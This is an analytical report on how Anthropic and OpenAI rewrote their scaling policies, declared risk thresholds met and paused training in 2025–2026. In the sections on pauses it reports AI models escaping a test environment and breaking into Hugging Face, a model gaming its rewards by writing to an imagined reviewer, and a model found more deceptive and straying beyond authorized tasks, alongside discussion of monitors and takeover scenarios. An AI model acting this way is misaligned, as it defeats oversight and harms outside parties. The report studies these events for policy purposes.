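Anthropic and OpenAI declared biological thresholds met because they could not be sure their models were below them, and Anthropic declared its research threshold met before any model had clearly reached it. Both companies did better than the theory of private information predicted, which was that developers would stay silent about a crossed threshold or run fewer tests to avoid finding one. The record therefore gives good support for a scenario in which a company admits that its model may be dangerous and adds safeguards it has already built.

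The record is much weaker evidence of what companies do when admitting that a threshold has been met would be expensive. Anthropic reported that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost to its operations, and the November determination did not require it to give up a product or a training run. In the worked example from the theory section, staying silent was the better option because pausing looked 5 worse than carrying on. If declaring costs almost nothing and hiding a met threshold risks a lawsuit, even an indifferent company will declare. These cases therefore can't show whether the same executives would declare a threshold met if that meant stopping their best model.

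Mowshowitz expects thresholds to influence companies without strictly binding them. He expects a company to change a threshold or find a way to ignore it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as though the threshold had been crossed if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. That would often produce sensible decisions, and he thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have been good so far. He would still rather see companies honor a threshold even when they think it shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release a model can always find reasons why it doesn't. If he is right about how companies behave, a modeler predicting a company's decision should ask how dangerous its leaders think the model is before looking at the threshold.

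Delay is a problem even for a developer acting in good faith. Almost four months passed between July 15, when METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and the determination on November 10. At double speed, that is nearly eight months of progress at the old rate. OpenBrain goes from ten times its normal research speed in June 2027 to a year of progress every week in September, so an equally long dispute over whether it had crossed a threshold would have outlasted the approach to its crisis. A scenario writer should probably treat "the trigger is met" as a period of months in which informed people disagree, and decide what the company does during that time.

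Outside evaluators could shorten that period if they saw the evidence as it came in. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular figures for how much AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company estimates, using ratings from its models, that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It also plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company with about as much access as its internal risk teams.

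This would be a clear improvement on earlier arrangements. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and an interview that Anthropic supplied, along with a few tests of its own over ten business days, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. In the later study, METR had sole control of its conclusions, while Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public could see. But METR could not declare the threshold met in either case. When it reported in November that Anthropic might have crossed the threshold months earlier, the policy required no action until Anthropic agreed.

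## Commitments that were rewritten: when, how and on what grounds

In the nine months before Anthropic declared its automated research threshold met, the company changed the definition of that threshold three times. It also dropped its promise to pause. A company that writes its own rule can avoid a halt without breaking the rule by rewriting the trigger, the safeguards it requires, or the duty to stop. But some of the rules companies wrote in 2023 were poor, so there can be good reasons to revise them. A scenario writer therefore needs to know how often companies revise their rules, which parts they change, and how close a model was to the trigger at the time.

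### Eight revisions in 21 months

Anthropic (2023) introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a series of protocols for managing the risks of increasingly capable AI systems, on September 19, 2023, and did not revise it for almost 13 months. It then revised the policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) lists all eight revisions in its changelog.

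| Version and date | Main changes | Part of the rule | How close the trigger was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 15, 2024 | A model's ability to replicate itself no longer triggers stricter safeguards; longer gap between tests; new AI research threshold; wider escape clause | Trigger, testing, escape clause | Fairly distant, since every model was still under ASL-2, the basic safeguards |
| 2.1, March 31, 2025 | Two research thresholds instead of one; new threshold for state weapons programs; no duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Trigger, testing | Seven weeks before ASL-3, when the dropped duty would have come due |
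| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | Fewer insiders to guard against | Safeguard | Eight days before ASL-3 |
| 3.0, February 24, 2026 | No implied promise to pause alone; lower research threshold removed; stronger security becomes a recommendation | Response, trigger, safeguard | Two weeks after Anthropic wrote that the lower research threshold was getting hard to rule out |
| 3.1, April 2, 2026 | Research threshold compares progress with what would happen without AI | Trigger | Seven months before Anthropic declared it met |
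| 3.2, April 29, 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Oversight | No trigger involved |
| 3.3, May 26, 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Trigger | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Research threshold also requires a doubling of the past pace; fewer employees see full Risk Reports | Trigger, oversight | One week before the date by which METR thinks a crossing was plausible |

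Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had not fully kept to the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. One round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline, and in one domain the testers had not designed their tests to show the required sixfold safety buffer. Version 2.0 extended the deadline to six months and dropped the buffer. Anthropic explained that the extra days had produced better tests and that nobody could yet predict a buffer with confidence. Both reasons are plausible and the lapses were small, but the company did relax both rules after failing to meet them.

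Version 2.0 also replaced tests specified in advance with a duty to argue that each model was far enough below the thresholds. This was stricter in one respect, because if Anthropic couldn't make the argument, it had to act as though the model had crossed them. But an outsider can check a score against a fixed mark more easily than judge an argument. Anthropic's reason was that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. On the relocation view, the new duty moved judgment from the people who would have written the tests to the executives who read the report.

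The 2024 change most relevant to takeover scenarios concerned models that can acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles without human help. METR had warned in 2023 that such systems might become impractical to shut down if even a few people supported them. This ability triggered stricter safeguards under version 1.0, but version 2.0 made it a checkpoint that prompted only more tests and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen the original level to have some threshold while it learned more, and that it now thought the ability at that level did not need ASL-3.

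### A wider way out

People who designed these policies worried from the start that careful developers would stop while careless ones rushed ahead. METR therefore suggested wording for an escape clause. A developer could sometimes keep scaling if it believed that its rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other ways to prevent this, including intensive advocacy for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was invoking the clause, that its own scaling was no longer safe, and that the danger was immediate.

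Anthropic's first clause covered fewer situations. According to GovAI, the company might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help with the defense. *Responsible Scaling*, an analysis from the AI policy institute IAPS, pointed out that the policy did not mention communicating with governments outside such an emergency. The analysis recommended that a government or industry body eventually standardize the thresholds.

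The second version, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was much broader. It covered any developer that passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The clause no longer required a bad actor or an imminent catastrophe. In such a case, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. Unlike METR's version, the clause did not require Anthropic to try everything else first.

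Anthropic put this clause in a footnote to the paragraph about how it could amend the policy. The first page described the policy only as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Much of the later argument over whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on which of the two passages people remembered.

By February 2026, according to version 3.0, the situation the clause addressed had not yet arisen. Anthropic changed the default instead of invoking the clause. GovAI describes the old policy as starting from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if its competitors lacked them, and the new one as starting from weaker safeguards that Anthropic will strengthen if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead. To lower a standard under an escape clause, a company has to announce that it is doing so. Under the new default,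 Anthropic can decline to adopt the stronger standard without invoking a clause, although it still has to discuss the gap in its Risk Reports.

### Eight days before ASL-3

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to narrow its ASL-3 security standard, which was supposed to protect models from theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, among others. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but it now excluded every insider working for a state and every "sophisticated" insider, meaning anyone who had access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic still promised to protect the weights from employees without such access. On May 22 it released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3.

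This footnote narrowed the standard, which made every step of Anthropic's pause rule less likely. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not provide immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If those were inadequate, the company would withdraw the model and, where the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

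Anthropic gave reasons about the threat and did not mention cost. It argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) was more likely to lead to this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. For automated research, the worry was sabotage by the AI system itself, which doesn't require anyone to steal the model.

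The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a single employee who posted the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. It also doesn't explain why the amendment came when it did, since it doesn't depend on any information from the spring of 2025 and Anthropic had published another revision only six weeks earlier. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says that people had interpreted the ASL-3 security goal in different ways, including one that was achievable but not very ambitious and another that was ambitious but not reasonably achievable. A company might well discover which version it could meet when it faced a deadline. Whether Anthropic would have missed the older standard is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the amendment prevented a pause or only tidied the wording.

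### Dropping the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removed the instructions for pausing and the general promise behind them, but kept the safeguards already in place. Security against state-backed thieves, which the old policy would have required at higher thresholds, became one of the new recommendations to the industry.

Anthropic gave three reasons. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company acting alone could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels. It had considered defining those levels so that it could comply easily, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found that harder to detect than an open rewrite. The policy would still have contained the words "we will pause", so it would have looked stronger than the rewritten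 one, but it would have had less effect because the company could easily meet the standard for avoiding a pause.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it by arguing that companies should seek the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of "business pain". He doesn't value profit for its own sake, but he expects burdensome rules with small benefits to provoke a backlash and lose credibility. He also says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies.

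His first argument is that rigid promises distort risk assessment. If staff expect a finding to have dire consequences for the company and, in their view, for the world, they will constantly have to argue that their models are below a threshold or that their safeguards are good enough. Without those consequences, they can just describe the risk. This fits the theory of private information, in which a heavier penalty gives a developer more reason to hide that it has crossed a threshold. But the theory also suggests having someone else do the assessment. Removing the consequences makes the company's reports more candid, but it also leaves fewer ways to act on them.

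Karnofsky also thought that some of the required safeguards were out of reach. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross the upper research threshold and the advanced weapons threshold. People inside the company understood the old policy to require protection from state-backed attackers at that point. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide this in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by putting so much into security that it would have a similar effect. RAND's report on model security states that its highest level, Level 5, is not currently possible.

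A pause rule only has an effect when the safeguards aren't ready. METR wrote in 2023 that safeguards for AI able to cause human extinction, or to automate AI research and so quickly lead to AI that could, might require scientific advances that would take an unpredictable amount of time. In that case, it said, a policy might commit to an indefinite pause. Karnofsky now prefers goals that are "ambitious but achievable", because he thinks staff work hard towards a target they can reach. A company that adopts only such goals will, by design, require no safeguard whose absence would stop it for long.

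His third argument is that a pause by one company alone would help less careful rivals. Some companies close behind the leaders would treat it as an opportunity, and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thought that in the politics of early 2026, a company that stopped and sounded the alarm would look deluded. He compared the situation to a game in which the leading player can most credibly offer a draw. Similarly, a company that has fallen behind has less influence when it asks everyone to slow down.

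Finally, he doubts that anyone can specify good conditions for a pause in advance. Whether stopping alone would help depends on the political environment, the company's evidence, and who would find that evidence convincing. A company is unlikely to be able to persuade others when it first believes its model is dangerous. He thinks a unilateral pause could still be right in some future circumstances, and has written a private document about what they might be. If he is right, a scenario writer cannot substitute a published trigger for the leaders' judgment, and the best guide to that judgment would be a document that outsiders cannot read.

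Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without the old policy. Researchers developed the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to do so, and many departments with other priorities had to cooperate in running them. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic also expected the ASL-3 security standard to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of employees to do security or related work. This effort is a reason to retain demanding targets, but it is weaker evidence about whether a company would stop after missing one.

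### Did the promise ever bind anyone?

Critics who replied to Karnofsky objected most to the idea that Anthropic had merely improved a policy it always meant to revise. One argued that the old text had never made clear when the company would pause, because that depended mostly on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. If they didn't, they would change the policy. On this view, the policy was never a commitment, because Anthropic could rewrite it at any time, and the company should have presented it as a description of its current plans.

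Karnofsky answered that "we can revise anytime" did not remotely describe his experience. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year of effort, during which he said the old policy burdened the company daily. The promise therefore had some force, since it was hard enough to rewrite that it stayed in place for a year after one of Anthropic's main advisers on the policy wanted it gone.

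How much this matters in a scenario depends on how quickly the policy can be amended. The crisis over Agent-4 in *AI 2027* lasts weeks, so a policy that took a year to amend would hold throughout it. But Anthropic published version 3.1 37 days after version 3.0, and changed the insider footnote six weeks after the previous revision. Those were much smaller changes, and nobody knows how quickly the board could remove a major promise if it felt it had to. Karnofsky wants future revisions to face somewhat less friction than version 3.0 did.

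The other dispute was about what employees had told people. One critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said that the policy bound them to the mast, like Odysseus, who had himself tied up so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. The critic said these employees had mentioned that the policy might change as the company learned more, but never that it depended on rivals adopting the same rules. Another critic wrote that people had made career decisions based on the promise to pause, and had expected Anthropic to adjust the safeguards rather than remove the if-then structure.

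Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this but was surprised to have seen so few specifics about who promised what. He had expected fundamental changes to such a new kind of policy, and said he would never have agreed that only the details would change. Another defender replied that the old text was clear about when Anthropic would pause, and that whether it could later be amended was a separate issue.

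The public documents partly support both sides. In the first policy, Anthropic called its rules commitments. *RSPs are pauses done right*, by an Anthropic employee, describes a success story in which companies commit to stop scaling at particular capability benchmarks and resume only after meeting safety targets. On the other side, the footnote on competitors was public from October 2024. Still, Karnofsky himself wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of being a unilateral commitment, and GovAI concludes that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

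A forecaster needs to know who would have punished a breach. Employees who joined because of the promise were among those who could have done so, by leaving or protesting. If they had understood it as a plan that the leaders might drop, they would have had less reason to do either when the company dropped it. The promise may therefore have constrained the company partly because people misunderstood it, and the 2026 debate corrected that misunderstanding. A similar promise by Anthropic would now probably persuade fewer people.

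One critic also argued that a company that matches a reckless rival's speed is no longer cautious, because "cautious" describes what a company does and is not a permanent trait. Another compared the new industry recommendations to a meat-eater's case for veganism. Several thought that political will depends partly on what AI companies tell the public, so Anthropic could not treat the lack of it as outside its control. The company's later calls for legislation, including Amodei's November 2026 essay, partly address these criticisms.

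GovAI's researchers began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive. They expect that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger, and a report that admits high risk but justifies deployment will attract less attention. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. But they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they prefer that it be honest about this than make a promise it would not keep.

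They also suggested modest promises that Anthropic could have made whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level. None of Karnofsky's four arguments counts strongly against these promises, since they would not stop the company for years or hand the lead to a rival. Anthropic's decision to abandon a demanding promise is easier to defend than its failure to replace it with several modest ones.

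### Three changes to one threshold

Version 2.2 had two thresholds for automated research. A model reached the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. It would then need ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to acceptable levels. The upper threshold was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which required at least the next level of security.

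Anthropic measured that acceleration in effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in how well developers use it. It estimated that from 2018 to early 2024, training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms multiplied effective compute by another 2.8 a year, and improvements made after training by another 3. Together, these factors give growth of about 35-fold a year (4.2 × 2.8 × 3). Two years of progress in one year would be roughly a 1,000-fold gain (35² = 1,225, which Anthropic rounded down).

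On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold. Crossing it would have required little more of Anthropic, because ASL-3 security was already in place and the company had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. The timing still looks bad, since removing the threshold spared Anthropic from having to argue that it had made the risk acceptable.

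Version 3.0 kept the upper threshold but shortened it to a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could take this to mean that AI made researchers twice as productive, so Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified that overall progress must double. Doubling overall progress is far harder than doubling researchers' productivity, for the reasons Cotra gave.

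Version 3.1 also added an alternative test of whether models could replace the company's research staff, and changed the baseline from the historical pace to the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI. In July, version 3.4 required a doubling against both baselines. It also required that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April it had been enough that it "could lead to" this.

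The table shows what difference the wording makes in three invented cases. It assumes that the 2018–2024 pace was also the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI, and that any acceleration seems likely to continue.

| What happens | Upper threshold, versions 2.1 to 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace and nothing else changes | Met | Met | Met |
| The pace stays the same but would have halved without AI | Not met | Met | Not met |
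| The pace doubles but would have risen by 20 percent without AI | Probably met | Not met | Not met |

The April revision therefore made the threshold easier to meet in one case and harder in another, which one would not expect from a company simply trying to escape it. The July revision only made it harder to meet. METR's estimates for October 2026 resemble the bottom row, because METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Under those estimates, the April revision changed the answer from "probably met" to "not met", and the July revision made no difference.

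Yet Anthropic declared the threshold met in November, relying partly on the models it expected to build. If it had narrowed the definition in July to avoid this, it gave up the advantage four months later. By then, however, the February revision had removed the general duty to pause when the threshold was met, and with it most of the reason to dispute the definition.

The threshold for novel weapons also became easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. Until May 2026 it covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Version 3.3 lowered the level of harm to something comparable with COVID-19 or worse, but required the model to stand in for a scarce, world-leading specialist. A model that gave such a team significant help, but couldn't replace the specialist, would no longer qualify. Anthropic said the new definition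 better matched the threat it was worried about. Without test results under both definitions, outsiders can't say which one a model would reach first.

### Competitors in other companies' policies

In October 2024, Anthropic broadened the escape clause that made its safeguards depend on its rivals. Within six months, three other developers had included similar clauses in their new or revised policies.

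In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's first framework, published the same month, didn't need a separate clause about other developers because its trigger already took their models into account.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed deployment only of models scoring "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, and further development only of those scoring "high" or lower. The April 2025 version replaced those limits with safeguards for each risk threshold. It also added an adjustment clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, provided they remain more protective than the rival's.

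OpenAI's condition prevents a direct race to the bottom, because the company must remain more protective than the rival it cites. But the least careful developer can still influence everyone else's minimum safeguards. In a hypothetical case where a rival's safeguards block 40 percent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's block 95 percent, OpenAI could in principle drop to 50 percent and still be more protective, provided that it judged the overall risk to be about the same. A modeler who includes several companies should not treat their triggers as independent, because one reckless release could loosen several policies in the same month.

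### Learning or evasion?

In its 2023 proposal, METR asked that policy changes not be rushed or opaque. Anthropic is fairly open about its changes, publishing each version with a changelog and usually a marked-up comparison. But a company can explain a change at length and still be evading its commitment, so it helps to check whether the company had learned something about the danger or only about how hard the commitment would be to keep. Pause commitments exist because stopping will look harder when the time comes, so discovering this is a poor reason to drop one. It is also useful to apply the old wording to later evidence and see whether it gives a different answer from the new wording.

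Most of the changes in version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy seem to reflect what the company had learned. It had a year of experience with its tests, no model was close to needing ASL-3 safeguards, and it added a threshold for AI research while relaxing the one for self-replication. The wider escape clause is an exception, because nothing learned from a year of testing required it.

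Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a more mixed case. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so it would soon have had to define them for ASL-4. It dropped this promise seven weeks before activating ASL-3, on the ground that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. That is true, and the same revision added two higher thresholds. But dropping the promise also let Anthropic put off specifying ASL-4's requirements in detail until it had an incentive to keep them weak.

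The insider amendment in version 2.2 has the worst timing. Anthropic made the safeguard easier to meet days before it was due, and cited no new evidence. The company's stated reasons do concern the danger, and they may be correct. Under a rule against weakening a safeguard within, say, 90 days of needing it, Anthropic would have had to make this argument earlier or meet the older standard first.

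Version 3.0 involved both kinds of learning. Anthropic learned about the danger itself when it found that dangerous capabilities are hard to measure. The behavior of rivals and governments affects how much good a pause would do, so even whoever made the original promise would want to consider it. But the difficulty of the higher security levels is a cost, and Anthropic had foreseen much of it. The company says that under its original plan it knew it would probably struggle to meet some later requirements alone, and hoped governments would be helping by then.

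The old wording could also have led to a different outcome in November 2026, when Anthropic declared an acceleration eight and a half months after rewriting the policy. If that acceleration also met the old upper threshold, version 2.2 would have required at least protection from state-backed thieves. Karnofsky had seen no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing or something close to it. Anthropic would have had to stop, publicly invoke its escape clause, or rewrite the policy after the trigger had been met.

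Of the later revisions, version 3.2 needs little defense because it gave outsiders more power. Versions 3.1 and 3.3 each made a threshold easier to meet in some respects and harder in others, so they look more like attempts to improve the definition. Version 3.4 narrowed a trigger that was close to being met, which is suspicious, but Anthropic then declared the trigger met anyway. Version 3.4 also reduced the guaranteed readership of the unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. The company cited secrecy and its own growth, which are real concerns, but the change also leaves fewer people able to notice an argument that is convenient for the company.

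A single revision rarely shows whether a company is being honest or evasive. Suppose that an honest company loosens a rule in 60 percent of its revisions, because first drafts tend to be too strict, and an evasive one does so in 90 percent. Someone who starts out thinking the two are equally likely should put the chance of evasion at 60 percent after one loosening and about 84 percent after four in a row. If the company then tightens one rule, the estimate falls to 56 percent, but this inference works only if the tighter rule constrains the company. Most of Anthropic's tightening since 2025 concerned reports, reviews and definitions, while the loosening included the requirements most likely to delay a model. An evasive company might do the same, so the tightening should count for less than this arithmetic implies.

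In a scenario, a company will probably amend its commitments well before the crisis. Karnofsky began arguing for the February 2026 rewrite a year before it happened and 21 months before Anthropic declared the threshold met. When he began, staff could already see what the higher levels would require. A modeler who applies a company's current policy to a model two years away is therefore probably using the wrong text. It would be better to ask which requirements the company's staff already consider unreachable, and to assume that those will be gone by the time a model triggers them.

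## Pauses decided by judgment in 2026

In the nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it chose to halt or delay part of its work at least six times. OpenAI paused some training and shelved a model, and the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market for almost three weeks. A published trigger clearly applied in only one of these cases, when OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model in August. In the others, people decided what to do once the problem appeared.

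| What stopped | Did a written trigger require it? | Who decided | How long | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to Anthropic's training environments, April | No | Anthropic | About a month | New specifications and reviews |
| Sale of two Anthropic models, June 12 | No | Commerce Department | 19 days | The models returned on July 1 |
| Some OpenAI training, summer | No | OpenAI | Two weeks | Tighter security and monitoring |
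| Some Anthropic training, summer | No | Anthropic | Several weeks, longer in places | A new monitoring system |
| Astra work below a new security standard, August 7 | Yes | OpenAI | Just under four weeks until first release | OpenAI judged its safeguards adequate |
| October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unclear | OpenAI | Until November | A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| General release of new Anthropic models, autumn | None cited | Anthropic | Open-ended | Better misuse classifiers |
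| Full internal use of an Anthropic model, autumn | None cited | Anthropic | Not stated | More testing and stronger controls |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, November | None cited | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress |
| Use of new Anthropic models in AI research | A new rule | Anthropic | 14 days per model | The calendar |

### A halt ordered by the government

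On June 5, according to The Next Web, Anthropic called for the leading labs to slow down together but did not pause on its own. Four days later it released Claude Fable 5, which briefly made it the clear leader in publicly available AI. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until July 1.

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the background. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The government then forced this withdrawal and asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, which Lawfare treats as licensing in practice. The details of the review process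 were still not public in August, so outsiders had no rule for predicting either decision.

The government stopped the leading American company within days of a release, although one might expect officials to protect the national lead. A scenario writer who looks only at the company's five decision points would miss this kind of halt. But taking a model off the market doesn't by itself prevent the company from using it internally, and the danger in *AI 2027* comes from internal use.

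### The summer incidents

In July, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company first paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the work case by case before allowing it to resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run of this type was still on hold on August 18.

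Anthropic also had incidents, three of which it reported on July 30. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it disclosed that it had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of the training had resumed by the time the report was published, but some environments were waiting for a manual review or a better monitor.

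Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that on August 14, between those two announcements, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. That statement is compatible with the pauses, which covered only part of the company's training. Still, someone who relied on the formal assessment would have expected Anthropic to pause less training than it did.

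The models' behavior caused these pauses, not a capability threshold. Capability thresholds also played no part in two earlier cases at Anthropic. In February the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards, for example by addressing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because staff were producing them faster than the company could check them. During the freeze it flagged faults in more than 10 percent of the environments in use.

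Anthropic used judgment to start the April freeze but set rules for ending it. Each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could be used in another training run. The company also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, and they had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to product work. As Hubinger had urged in 2023, Anthropic wrote down what would end the pause, but it also judged whether its own teams had met the criteria.

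The incidents also led both companies to adopt small pause triggers that work within minutes. If the model seems to be trying to escape its test environment, Anthropic's new monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. At OpenAI, a likely breach of an important security boundary sends an urgent alert to three teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, called this an automatic pause, but according to OpenAI's wording, people still have to make the pause.

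OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as Karnofsky's if-then commitments did. A similar rule for the probes that flagged Agent-4's thoughts about takeover would have stopped its work while the safety team investigated. But following such a rule is much easier for one training run than for a company's whole research workforce, and OpenBrain's 300,000 copies of Agent-4 were closer to a workforce.

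### When OpenAI's written trigger applied

On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required.

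This is the best evidence from 2026 for the substitution view. OpenAI acted on doubt, before it had shown that the model was dangerous, and some of the consequences applied specifically to Astra. OpenAI monitored reinforcement learning and tool-using tests for all models above a certain capability, but for Astra it monitored every use of the model with tools. It also required its strictest security for work involving Astra, and on August 18 a significant number of Astra tasks were still paused because they did not meet that standard. OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

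But the trigger left most later decisions to OpenAI. The company defined the new security requirements in the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and some Astra training continued in environments that met them. It was also rewriting the framework during the slowdown, because much of it dated from 2023, when the dangers were theoretical. The incident had already given OpenAI a reason to slow down, so nobody can say how much of the delay the trigger added.

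OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organizations, with wider access to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company kept the strongest cybersecurity abilities for a small group of trusted testers. The trigger therefore worked as the designers of if-then commitments had hoped, by making the company put safeguards in place before release. But outsiders had no fixed standard for judging whether four weeks were enough.

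### The model that OpenAI shelved

Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

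OpenAI had set some kind of standard in advance, announcing on August 18 that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. But it named no test or passing score, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra missed a threshold set beforehand or whether executives saw the results and judged them too poor. If there was a threshold, the decision came close to following a trigger, though nobody outside the company could use that trigger to make a forecast.

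OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision left it without a new flagship model for perhaps only a few weeks. A company will find it easier to shelve a model if it can expect a better-behaved successor soon. OpenBrain's safety team had only an older, weaker model to offer as an alternative.

### What Anthropic announced on November 30

Amodei's essay of November 30 describes four restrictions. Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models. It had limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. It had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable.

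Anthropic delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, according to a paragraph of the essay that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The release pause is a separate measure with no stated length. In the press, Johnson took the six-week delay to be a delay to the release of a finished model, while Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, correctly separated the two.

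Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay to pretraining. Anthropic had recently decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it could meet at the time. Anthropic set this standard and found that it fell short at about the same time, and it will also decide in January whether it has done enough. The delay came within weeks of Anthropic determining that it had met its automated research threshold, but Amodei presented the delay as voluntary, not required by the policy.

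Anthropic used the time to find and fix security problems in its internal systems, totaling more than 18,000 by the end of November. In recent months it had also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and it was moving more than 100 others. These transfers may matter more than the dates, because a delay helps little if everyone spends it preparing the next training run.

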